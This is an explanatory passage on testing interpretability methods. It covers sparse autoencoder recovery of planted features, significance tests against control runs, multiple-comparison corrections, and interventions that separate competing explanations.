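Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active per input. They gave the SAEs the correct width and L0. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered three, although it explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three types recovered 7–9%, mostly the most frequent ones.

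Correct settings therefore don't guarantee correct concepts, and planted data can reveal wrong concepts when the variance explained can't. But the best method on planted data may not be the best on real data. On Gemma's activations, TopK lost its advantage, and its partly random versions did almost as well as the trained one, as was the case for the other types. The planted features were also independent of one another, which real features usually aren't.

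A user can make the test more realistic by planting a concept in real data. For example, the user could stamp a small mark on some photographs of one class, fine-tune the network on them and check which settings lead the explainer to return the mark as a concept. The network may not have learned to use the mark, so before judging the explainer, the user has to add the mark to photographs of other classes and see whether the predictions change. If the predictions don't change, an explainer that leaves out the mark has made no mistake.

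Varying how often the mark appears shows how rare a concept can be before the explainer stops detecting it. This would reveal an m that is too small or a neighbourhood size K that averages rare concepts away. It can't show whether the same settings work for concepts less distinct than a stamped mark. For example, a threshold β that perfectly separates marked from unmarked photographs may still be wrong for "fur" or "sarcasm".

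### Significance tests

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because it tested many places without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of neural networks need the same safeguards, and proposes comparing each result with many control runs:

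p = (1 + number of control runs that score at least as high) / (1 + number of control runs)

With 20 control runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. The control can be a network with random weights, a partly trained network, or the same data with shuffled labels. Comparing the concepts with random ones in the trained network tests whether they are better than arbitrary directions.

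TCAV shows why the control runs are necessary. In a final linear layer, a small step in a given direction changes a class's logit by the same amount for every image. The TCAV score is therefore 0 or 1 for almost any direction, including a random one. About half of all random directions get the maximum score of 1, so a score of 1 for "stripes" does not distinguish it from a random direction (p is about 0.5). The control runs would show that this layer is unsuitable for TCAV.

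*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* experiments with probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of BERT detected sentiment better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the randomised copies. The paper cautions that the other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the word embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. The test measures what training added, so a concept can fail it even if the network relies on it.

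Testing many concepts makes false positives likely. If 20 concepts are all meaningless and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one has p below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 limit by the number of tests. For 20 concepts, the limit becomes 0.0025, which requires at least 399 control runs.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict than Bonferroni and limits the expected share of false positives among the concepts that pass. The user sorts the p-values from low to high, compares the first with 0.05 × 1/m, the second with 0.05 × 2/m and so on, then keeps everything up to the last one within its limit. Suppose ten concepts have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.030 and five above 0.2. Bonferroni keeps the two at or below 0.005. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four, because 0.019 is below its limit of 0.020 while 0.030 is above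 its limit of 0.025.

For a dictionary of 32,768 features, a Bonferroni correction would require more than 650,000 control runs. Testing fewer features, chosen using other data, is more practical. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses separate parts of its text data to train each SAE, select features and judge them. It considers only concepts that occur at least 60 times in the selection data, and tests 150 features per SAE.

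Each control run also has to repeat the process of choosing settings. If a user tries 24 combinations of settings for the fitted concepts but only one for the random concepts, the fitted concepts have 24 chances to score well by luck, and the p-value will be too small.

### Different explanations that pass the same test

Significance tests can reject an explanation that is no better than chance, but several incompatible explanations may pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. In one explanation the network uses only A, and in another it uses only B. Setting the unit that an explanation leaves out to zero never changes the output, so both explanations match the network's output perfectly. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help choose between them,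 because they are equally simple.

An intervention can distinguish the correct explanation, which includes both units, from those that include only A or only B. If the input is 0 and the user sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that includes only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that includes only A. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions are needed, so when two settings give different concepts that pass the same controls, the user should report both sets unless an intervention rules one out.
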